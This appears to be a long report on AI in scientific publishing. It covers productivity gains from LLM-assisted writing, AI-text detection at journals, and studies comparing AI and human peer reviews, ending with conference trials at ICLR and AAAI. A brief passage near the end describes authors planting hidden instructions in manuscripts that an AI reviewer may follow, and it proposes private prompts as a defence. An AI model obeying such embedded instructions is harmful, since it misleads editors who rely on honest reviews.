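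Authors can publish quickly when they have a reason to hurry. *Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* (Welsh, Lu and colleagues, 2018) examined 341 trials in six leading medical journals and found a median of 14.8 months from the last data collection to publication. The ten trials with the freshest data, mostly on hepatitis C or Ebola, took between two weeks and six months, including peer review. Trials funded by industry alone appeared about 180 days sooner than government-funded ones. Companies have a commercial reason to publish, and Koli and colleagues point out that they also employ writing teams. AI can give a university laboratory something like a writing team, but it doesn't give the laboratory a commercial reason to publish.

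### How much time AI saves

Anthropic's claim about writing clinical trial reports in minutes covers only one task, which took a sixth of the time to acceptance at HALT-C. For research papers, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who edit the management journal *Organization Science*, think that authors can now write in days what used to take weeks or months, and that AI also speeds up data cleaning and statistical coding. Their view, in *More Versus Better*, is an impression rather than a measurement.

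The number of papers researchers produce is an indirect measure of time saved. If they write faster and spend the same hours on research, they should produce more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using about 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints came from bioRxiv, arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and SSRN (social science and law).

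Nobody records which authors use AI, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from abstracts. They measured how often each word appears in abstracts from before 2023, when few authors had access to a chatbot. They then had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite those abstracts and measured the frequencies again. They counted a new abstract as AI-assisted if its words resembled the rewritten set more than the original one. They treated an author as an AI user from the month of the author's first such abstract, and compared the author's output before and after that month with that of similar authors who had no such abstract yet.

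AI users posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. If the whole gain on bioRxiv came from working faster, each paper would have taken about 35% less time. That saving seems too large to come from drafting alone. Drafting took 3 of the 8 months that HALT-C's teams needed to produce a manuscript, so a team that worked on one paper at a time would have finished 60% more papers if drafting had taken no time at all. A 52.9% gain would therefore have required removing nearly all the work of drafting, which the models of 2023 and early 2024 could not have done. Authors may also have used them for coding and reading, or some of the gain may have had nothing to do with AI.

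The pattern across authors suggests that help with writing explains at least part of the increase in output. Authors whose names and institutions suggested that English was not their first language gained the most. For those with Asian names at institutions in Asia, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. A tool that only sped up statistics would probably not help one group about twice as much as the other. Names are a poor guide to anyone's English, but this error should shrink the difference between the groups rather than create it.

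### More names or more papers

An increase in papers per author does not always mean more papers in total. Suppose two researchers each write two papers a year alone. If they list each other as co-authors on every paper, each is credited with four papers a year, but the total is still four.

This seems to have happened on arXiv. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) counted papers there without trying to detect AI. The category for AI research more than quadrupled in recent years, but in most other fields growth sped up only slightly, if at all. Authors who had already posted before 2020 put their names on noticeably more papers each year, but their output stayed flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Papers did not contain more theorems either.

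Brand's totals do not rule out a real gain among AI users. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from shifts in word frequencies that AI had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics by September 2024. If a fifth of authors used AI and each wrote 36% more, the total would rise by about 7%, which is easy to miss when counts vary from year to year. But larger teams probably explain part of what Kusumegi and colleagues measured on arXiv. Brand did not examine bioRxiv, so it is unclear how far the same applies to biology.

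### Good prose stops being a sign of good work

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed what an editor can learn from a paper's writing. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of merit.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without detected AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers. Publication is a weak measure of merit here because the typical bioRxiv preprint takes more than six months to reach a journal, and many of these had not had that long. But the result also held for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, where the team could use reviewers' scores instead.

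Elaborate prose used to take effort and some command of the subject, so an editor with ten minutes could use it as a quick but unreliable way to screen papers. AI can now produce it with little effort from the author. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead judge papers by the reputation of the authors and their universities. That would hurt many of the researchers whom AI has recently helped to write in English.

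### What one journal received

*Organization Science* is not a biomedical journal, but its records include submitted manuscripts that were never published anywhere. Gartenberg and colleagues analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores text from 0% (fully human) to 100% (fully AI-generated).

Submissions to the journal were 42% higher in January 2024 to November 2025 than in January 2022 to November 2023. The journal describes this as the rise since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the earlier period includes a year when ChatGPT was already available. Between the two periods, the number of abstracts with little or no AI text fell, and the number of AI-assisted abstracts rose by more than that. By early 2026, most submissions contained some AI writing.

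Abstracts also became harder to read. In January 2026 the average abstract scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on a standard readability formula than in January 2021. AI-written abstracts had longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns, but they also had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific details.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
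| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors did not see these scores, and Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors were unlikely to have recognised the text as AI-written. Manuscripts with light AI use did as well as human ones, and those with heavy use did much worse. AI may not have harmed the papers, though, because the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant when the team compared manuscripts by the same author. That comparison used less data, but it suggests that heavy AI use is more common among authors whose papers the journal would have rejected anyway.

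Teams made up entirely of authors at institutions outside the English-speaking world had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and using AI also did not narrow this gap. Gartenberg and colleagues list choice of topic and theoretical framing among the possible reasons, and these may be bigger obstacles at this journal than unpolished English.

To find out who was sending the extra papers, the team compared 48 business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publications in 24 journals with 48 similar schools that had not. After ChatGPT appeared, each school in the first group sent about one more paper every ten months than its counterpart, and the increase was entirely in papers containing AI text. More than half of the extra papers fell in the 15–30% band, where papers did as well as those written by people. So pressure to publish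 seems to have increased submissions, but the extra papers were not mainly the worst ones.

The journal coped by recruiting. It went from 6 deputy editors to 11, and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60.

### AI text in the reviews

Some reviewers also used AI. Gartenberg and colleagues scored the 10,389 reviews that people had typed or pasted into the journal's system, 79% of the total, for AI writing. By early 2026 more than 30% of these reviews showed some AI writing, and the fastest growth was in reviews scored as 30% to 70% AI.

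The team also compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text were about as long as the others but much harder to read, and they used more words about theory and fewer about data. Word counts are a crude measure of what a reviewer cares about, but if AI has the same effect in medicine, it would matter more there because medical journals rely on reviewers to question the data. Rejection rates were no different for manuscripts with AI-assisted reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignored these reports and relied on the other reviewer or their own judgement, which would mean that the time reviewers saved created extra work for editors.

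### Detectors and before-and-after comparisons

All these estimates of AI use depend on detectors that can recognise only AI-written prose. In an independent test, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. But researchers rarely submit exactly what a model wrote. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline their own article, find better phrasing and write the code for their figures, then revised the article heavily by hand. Pangram gave it a score of 8.8% and classed it as human.

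A detector therefore sorts authors partly by how carefully they edit, because it puts those who rework AI text in the human group and those who paste it in unchanged in the AI group. This makes AI-assisted papers look worse than they are, and may explain some of the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found. Abstracts are also an imperfect guide to whole papers. In a sample of 230 manuscripts, some had almost no AI text in the abstract but a lot in the body.

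Another difficulty is that Kusumegi and colleagues can identify an author as an AI user only when their detector flags a paper the author has posted. Someone entering a productive period, perhaps because several projects have just finished, posts more papers and so is more likely to be flagged. The apparent effect of AI would then include papers the author would have posted anyway. The researchers ran many checks and found a gain each time, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

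Simple comparisons over time have the opposite weakness, because they also attribute other changes to AI. The number of scientific articles was already growing by about 6.6% a year before ChatGPT. At that rate, submissions to *Organization Science* would have risen by about 14% in two years, so the journal received about 25% more submissions than the earlier trend would predict.

The same caution applies to biomedicine. Silverchair reported a 33% rise in submissions in a single year, which is far above the old trend and too fast to be explained by growth in the number of scientists. But submissions to *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology* had already quadrupled by 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in late November of that year.

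### The case for the extra papers

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is giving their field more research rather than better research. Their table gives some reason to doubt that the extra papers are all bad. Since ChatGPT's release, the journal has invited revisions of 485 manuscripts, and 156 of them, nearly a third, had an AI score above 15%. Many of those 156 would have been written without AI, but probably not all.

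Medicine probably has more to gain, because so much of its finished research is never written up. According to Song and colleagues, about half of medical studies never appear in a journal. If a third of those are missing for lack of time or low priority, AI could in principle add about 16 papers for every 50 published now. Only 11% of the unpublished studies were missing because the investigators thought them poorly done. Patients took part in many of the unpublished studies, and funders have already paid for them. Some also have negative results, and leaving those out makes treatments look better than they are.

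Sixteen is an upper limit because surveys count "lack of time" and "low priority" together, and faster writing helps only with lack of time. Easier writing also leads to papers that should not have been written. Of the 412 manuscripts with the highest AI scores that *Organization Science* rejected, about 8 (1.9%) have already appeared in other journals, none of them selective. The share for rejected manuscripts written mostly by people is 0.8%. These numbers are small, and many other manuscripts may still be under review.

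Funders can deal with low priority more directly by withholding money. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds medical research, holds back 10% of each grant until the researchers publish a full report, and it has its own journal for these reports. Since 2002, 98% of its studies have been published.

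## Controlled comparisons of AI and human reviews

The AI-assisted reports at *Organization Science* probably mixed reviewers' own judgement with a chatbot's text, so they can't show how well a model reviews a manuscript by itself. To test that, researchers give the same manuscript to a model and to human experts and have judges compare the reviews. If the AI review is as good, an editor could use it when a reviewer never replies. Results so far conflict, partly because the studies used models of very different ages and defined a good review in different ways.

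### One criticism at a time

Most comparisons give each review a single overall mark. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead splits reviews into individual criticisms. It uses 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals (73 from *Nature Communications*), with 38 in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health. The journals had published the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted the pre-review manuscripts, so the AI reviewers could work from the same version as the human reviewers.

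GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers. The models could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' sites to keep the models from finding the published papers or their reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper.

Then 45 scientists, each matched to papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They first judged whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly, and rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The composite score is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were "fully positive", meaning correct, rated 2 for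 significance and well supported.

If a reviewer of the kidney paper complains that the authors did not assign the mice to groups at random, but the methods section describes the randomisation, the criticism fails at the first step. A correct complaint about a mislabelled axis fails at the second step, because minor presentation problems count as marginal. A correct and important complaint fails at the third step if the reviewer cites nothing to support it.

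The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

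GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by about 12 percentage points, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. The AI reviewers did well because their correct criticisms were more important, but they were also wrong more often. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was incorrect or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the best human reviewer's.

Limiting AI reviews to five criticisms probably helped the models, because a reviewer with only five slots will leave out typos and other minor points, which lower a human reviewer's percentage. Kim and colleagues instead consider the limit a stricter bar for AI. Human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms per review on average and the AI reviewers 4.2. Each time a scientist rated a paper, the top human had supplied about 5 fully positive criticisms and GPT-5.2 about 2.4. Authors who received only the AI review would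 have had better advice on average, but about half as many of the most useful criticisms.

When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best human on 48.6% of papers and the worst human on 73.4%. They could presumably tell which reviews came from AI, because the AI reviewers used a fixed format of claims and quotations, and this may have lowered the AI scores. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski told half of their judges that AI might have been involved in the reviews they were rating. Those judges gave an average rating of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.7 from the rest.

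All 82 papers eventually appeared in print, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that no journal should publish.

### Where the AI reviewers failed

The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness in an AI review. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the CERN collaboration keeps them internal and nobody expects authors to publish them. The specialist called the comment irrelevant.

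Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 described criticisms that the paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript included the equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the models' limited working memory. An agent that has read the paper, the supplement and the code may run out of space and replace what it read with a summary, which loses details. The other common complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated one another and that their reviews were vague or wordy.

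The AI reviewers were better than people at tedious checks. Of the 132 comments that praised them, 45 were about statistics and methods and 28 were about reading the authors' code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted not doing this regularly because it takes too long.

AI reviewers repeated each other more often than human reviewers did, which matters to an editor who wants several opinions. Kim and colleagues paired each reviewer's criticisms of a paper with every other reviewer's and counted the pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers matched, compared with 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the places that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

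Replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer loses much less. A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first reviewer's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. No human reviewer made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should supplement a human panel, not replace it.

### Paid experts against Claude

The comparison most favourable to AI comes from the social sciences. Gary King directs Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before journal submission. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used every eligible rapidPeer submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews.

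These reviews were unusually good. Specialists chose the reviewers, who had to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half and be helpful to the authors. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the paper and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and it had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

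The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. It ranked the two reviews of each paper overall, then on up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and sources. Models sometimes favour whichever text they read first, so GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and was inconsistent on the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). One chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins, and King and Worthington do not explain the difference. In the individual areas, the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs.

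Three former editors of leading journals also judged 10 pairs of reviews each, without knowing that AI had written one review in every pair. They preferred the AI review in 26 of the 30 judgements.

King and Worthington also checked the reviewers' claims against the manuscripts. For the matched AI reviewer, 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) found an error in a claim, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human experts. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI reviewers made more errors than the best human. The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the definition of an error probably explains more, because King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Under that definition, GPT-5.2's complaint about missing details in the CERN paper would not have counted as an error, since the details were missing and only a particle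 physicist would know that this didn't matter.

### Whether the judges favoured AI prose

King and Worthington cite research finding that language models can prefer reviews written by other language models, even those from a different company. They also cite work showing that overall quality scores can overrate fluent but generic AI reviews. To test for the first problem, they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead both after this rewriting and when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length. The check of claims against manuscripts was meant to catch the second problem.

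GPT-5.5 made its overall rankings from the reviews alone, so it could not detect when a confident criticism was based on a misreading of the paper. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that King and Worthington repeated the ranking after giving the judge the full manuscript. The AI review still ranked higher in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

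These checks make it unlikely that style explains the result, but the judge and the reviewer could still have similar standards for a good review. Two models trained on similar text may both favor a complete list of problems, while a specialist might prefer a single remark that changes the analysis. Kim and colleagues later built an automated benchmark in which an AI judge replaces the scientists. The AI judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 60.0% for the scientists. The model wrote new reviews for the benchmark, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the AI judge appears far more lenient than the experts. It might be equally lenient with human reviews.

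The editors' judgements are therefore the better evidence, although there were only 30 of them and the editors had not read the manuscripts. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) repeats a further criticism that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz also objects that almost all the papers were quantitative and that an AI drew up the areas on which the judge compared the reviews. Erz still accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and has used them on drafts for years.

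King and Worthington did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review than after a human one. They also did not study what would happen if journals everywhere switched to AI reviewers, or whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish. They say more evidence is needed from outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. A biomedical reviewer has to judge laboratory techniques, animal models and patient data, which rarely come up in social science.

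### Medical journals

*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiac imaging journal, half accepted and half rejected. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 41 reviews, using a mode that lets them research a question at length, and another 77 human reviews came from the journal's records. Two investigators removed bullet points, stock headings and other signs of AI writing, and two experienced editors then scored every review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria without knowing who had written it.

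Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and clarity of the recommendation. Their results also show a small AI advantage on a sixth, understanding of the manuscript, and about equal scores for politeness. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 in total, against 11.4 for the human reviews.

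The AI recommendation, reduced to "reject" or "do not reject", matched the journal's final decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%). The majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%), after Zancanaro and colleagues excluded ties. With so few manuscripts, the AI's true rate could be anywhere from just over half to about 80%, and tossing a coin would match half of the decisions. The AI nearly equalled the human reviewers even though the editors had read the human reviews before deciding and the AI had no influence on the outcome.

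Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok reached the opposite conclusion when they compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal. They found that the human reviews contained more detailed and more varied points, and concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement.

*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 reviews of 300 manuscripts from three journals with 705 reviews by 324 ophthalmologists. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of the manuscripts, while each model recommended rejecting only 2%. The models also made the same comments in many reviews. GPT-4o commented on novelty in 75% of its reviews and on sample size in 60%, often taking these points from the manuscript's own limitations section.

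Two studies presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into journals, favoured AI. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, had five models review five submissions to the *BMJ*, and an editor scored the AI reviews and ten human ones. The AI reviews scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.1 against 2.7 out of 5), on comments about writing and presentation (3.7 against 1.8) and on constructiveness (4.0 against 3.0). These are early results from a study that will cover 200 submissions. Livaudais and Iourovitski, whose company develops an AI reviewer called Symby, compared reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. Human reviews averaged 3.3 out of 5 and GPT-4's averaged 3.1, but reviews by people working with GPT-4 averaged 3.9.

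| Study | Manuscripts | AI reviewer | Judges | Higher rated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Livaudais and Iourovitski | 100, physics, mathematics and machine learning | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3, Symby | 73 researchers and editors | Human with AI |
| Moshirfar and colleagues | 300, ophthalmology | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 | 2 observers | Human |
| Alahdab and colleagues | 5, *BMJ* | Five models, including GPT-4o and o3 | 1 editor | AI on three of eight items |
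| Zancanaro and colleagues | 40, cardiology | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | 2 editors | AI on most criteria |
| Kim and colleagues | 82, *Nature* family | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 45 specialists | GPT-5.2 by share of good criticisms |
| King and Worthington | 124, social science | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 and 3 former editors | AI |

Newer models generally did better, but age can't fully explain the results. Moshirfar and colleagues and Alahdab and colleagues both used GPT-4o and a version of Gemini 1.5, but reached opposite results. Their scoring scales differed. The ophthalmology scale gave two or more points out of three for detail only if the reviewer cited line numbers. The prompt did not ask for them and neither model supplied any, so each scored 1.00 for detail. The *BMJ* scale rewarded clear, constructive comments, which language models produce easily.

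Prompts and tools mattered too. Moshirfar and colleagues gave their models two sentences of instructions and the manuscript, whereas Kim and colleagues let theirs read the authors' code and look up other papers.

The human reviewers also differed. In Kim and colleagues' study, the best and worst human reviewers of a paper were 12 points apart, about the same as the gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human. The same AI can therefore lose to careful reviewers in one study and beat tired ones in another. Weak human reviews probably don't explain why the AI did better in King and Worthington's study, since the experts were well paid, but another AI did most of the judging.

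According to the best current evidence, a recent model with good instructions finds flaws at least as well as a good human reviewer, though it tends to make different mistakes.

### Importance and novelty

In the kidney paper's first review, one expert thought the advance was too small for the journal. The significance ratings in Kim and colleagues' study measure whether a criticism matters to the paper, not how important the paper is. Even on that narrower question, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed only 60% of the time.

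The older models were clearly poor at judging whether a manuscript should be published. Moshirfar and colleagues describe two manuscripts that human reviewers rejected and the AI recommended accepting. One was well written, but its basic science belonged in another journal. The other described a new surgical technique, which the reviewers rejected largely because it cost more than the standard one without a clear benefit. The newer models tested by Zancanaro and colleagues were much less lenient, recommending rejection 41% of the time. They still favoured publishing 8 of the 20 manuscripts that the journal had rejected, which may not have been a mistake, and the majority of human reviewers did the same for 7 of 16.

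Recent models remain weaker on subjective questions. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 160 research abstracts. The models agreed moderately with human experts on overall quality and specific content, but their reliability fell sharply on subjective criteria. *Just Ask the Model* compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts' evaluations of about 50 social-science papers. The models' ratings correlated well with the experts' average but pulled extreme scores towards the middle of the scale. That is a serious fault for a selective journal, which mainly needs to identify the few exceptional papers.

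Similarly, James Zou, a computer scientist who studies AI reviewing, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is good at spotting gaps but people are still needed for judgement calls. Turner thinks King and Worthington's results support giving AI more of the work of improving papers, but wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper deserves space in a journal.

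Human judgement of importance is an unreliable standard for testing AI reviews. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Every manuscript that the cardiology journal rejected has since been published. Editors' decisions may be wrong, so a model that matches them may not be judging importance well. A stronger test would check whether AI or human reviewers better predicted which findings held up or proved useful years later, but none of these comparisons followed papers for that long.

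### Disagreement among AI reviewers, and manipulation

At Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI, three AI reviewers scored the submissions on a six-point scale. Their average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2. A paper's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and by at least 3 points for 49% of papers.

Much of this disagreement comes from some reviewers scoring more generously than others. If these differences in generosity had been constant, every paper would have shown a gap of 1.9 points, which an editor could correct by adjusting the scores. Constant differences can't explain all the gaps of 3 points or more. In the abstracts study the three models agreed well, perhaps because they were scoring short texts against set criteria. Together with the overlap that Kim and colleagues found, this suggests that models tend to identify the same problems but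 differ in how much weight they give them. An editor who relied on a single model would get its level of strictness along with its criticisms.

Authors could also try to influence an AI reviewer. King and Worthington list vulnerability to manipulation among the known worries about AI review, and Dolan mentions instructions hidden in a manuscript, which a model may follow but human readers don't notice. Authors in the comparisons above mostly wrote for human reviewers and had no reason to try this, so the results probably overstate how reliable AI reviews would be once authors expected them.

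Authors can do something similar openly by revising a paper until a model stops objecting. This may improve the paper, or it may only teach the authors what the model looks for. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official prompt so authors can review their own papers with it and submit the AI's report with a letter about any remaining disagreements. The editor would then run a second review with a private prompt, which would make it harder to tailor a paper to the AI reviewer.

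### Minutes and days

Almost all of these studies measured the quality of reviews but not how long papers took. Zancanaro and colleagues, an exception, reported that AI reviews took 2 to 6 minutes each, whereas human reviews arrived after a median of 17 days (range 6 to 41). They point out that the reviewers were not working for all of that time. In the abstracts study, human reviewers took more than two weeks to finish ratings that needed roughly 16 hours of combined work.

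An AI review saves those days only where it replaces a human report, and somebody may then have to check the AI's work. Because one criticism in seven is wrong, an editor can't simply forward an AI review to the authors as a list of required changes. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent about 4.3 hours on each paper, which included reading it and rating all of its reviews. Checking one AI review should take less time, but it still requires an available expert.

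In March, Turner and two colleagues wrote a paper proposing AI as a form of quality control in peer review. They returned a revision in under a week, but at least one reviewer was unavailable or did not respond, and the paper had been in review for more than six months.

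## AI in working journals and conferences

AI can write a review in minutes, but journals and conferences have to fit that review into a process that also involves editors, deadlines and human reviewers. Several have tried this with live submissions since late 2024. The two largest trials took place at computer science conferences, which review papers much as journals do but on a fixed schedule. A faster review there can't bring a decision forward, so conference trials can only test whether AI improves reports or saves reviewers work. Evidence on time to decision has to come from journals, and there is very little of it.

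### AI comments on 19,000 reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received 11,603 submissions for 2025, 61% more than the year before. Authors at such conferences often complain of short reviews that call a paper "not novel" without saying why. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested whether AI could help reviewers write better reviews. Their system read each submitted review and sent the reviewer private comments, which the reviewer could ignore.

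The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer had asked only how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for one version of Llama and asked whether that answered the question. The reviewer then asked about a newer version and named a dataset.

Each set of comments came from five successive calls to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls independently drafted comments from the paper and the review, which gave a wider range of suggestions than one call would have. A third merged the two lists, a fourth removed anything inaccurate, unclear or petty, and a fifth set out each remaining suggestion beside the reviewer's own words. The system then ran four reliability tests to check that the feedback made a constructive suggestion, addressed the reviewer,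 added something to what the reviewer had written, and followed the right format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

None of the four tests checked facts. To guard against false claims, the team told the model to comment on a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage in the paper. As a result, the model rarely commented on misunderstandings, and nearly all its comments asked reviewers to be more specific.

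Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned papers to three equal groups, in which the system considered none, half or all of the reviews. In total, it considered 22,467 of the conference's 44,831 reviews. It commented on 18,946 of these, leaving out 2,692 that it rated good enough already and 829 on which it failed its own tests.

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The difference was about 3,300 extra revisions for roughly $11,000 of computing. Reviews grew by an average of 21 words in the selected group and 7 in the control group. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. Thakkar and colleagues took those cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement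 was probably smaller.

Authors' replies were 6% longer when the system had considered the review, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one such review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team did not measure how much time reviewers and authors spent, but the longer reviews, replies and answers suggest slightly more work for both. Clearer criticism could still save time at a journal, where authors who misunderstand a vague request may need another round of revision. That effect can't be tested at a conference with a single discussion period.

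### What reviewers thought of the comments

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 ICLR reviewers who had used the tool and interviews with nine of them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the comments, on average, 4.5 for relevance, 4.2 for usefulness and 3.9 for constructiveness. Of those surveyed, 57% had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so the sample probably overrepresents keen reviewers. It was also 88% male, and nine in ten had not finished a doctorate.

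Several reviewers admitted that the AI's comments had made their reviews clearer but still didn't consider the tool useful. They found reading and judging the manuscript the hard part of reviewing, but the AI had helped with the wording. The comments also arrived after they thought they had finished. One interviewee compared the tool to a critic and refused to go back to a completed draft. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

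The interviewees wanted help earlier in the review, such as a summary of the paper or a search for older work with the same idea. This might reduce the six hours a review takes. But Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study, by three of the same researchers, of people who wrote reviews with ChatGPT. ChatGPT helped them summarise papers and word their judgements, but the total time per review did not fall because they had to verify its output.

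That study used an older model, and a better one would make fewer mistakes. Reviewers would still have to check its output, because they can't tell in advance which statements are wrong. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, about one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was incorrect or unclear, and a reviewer who puts their name to a report has to find these errors.

### One AI review for each of 22,977 papers

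The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further and had AI review the papers themselves. Its 2026 conference received about 30,000 submissions, twice as many as the year before, and needed more than 28,000 committee members. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that every paper that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews.

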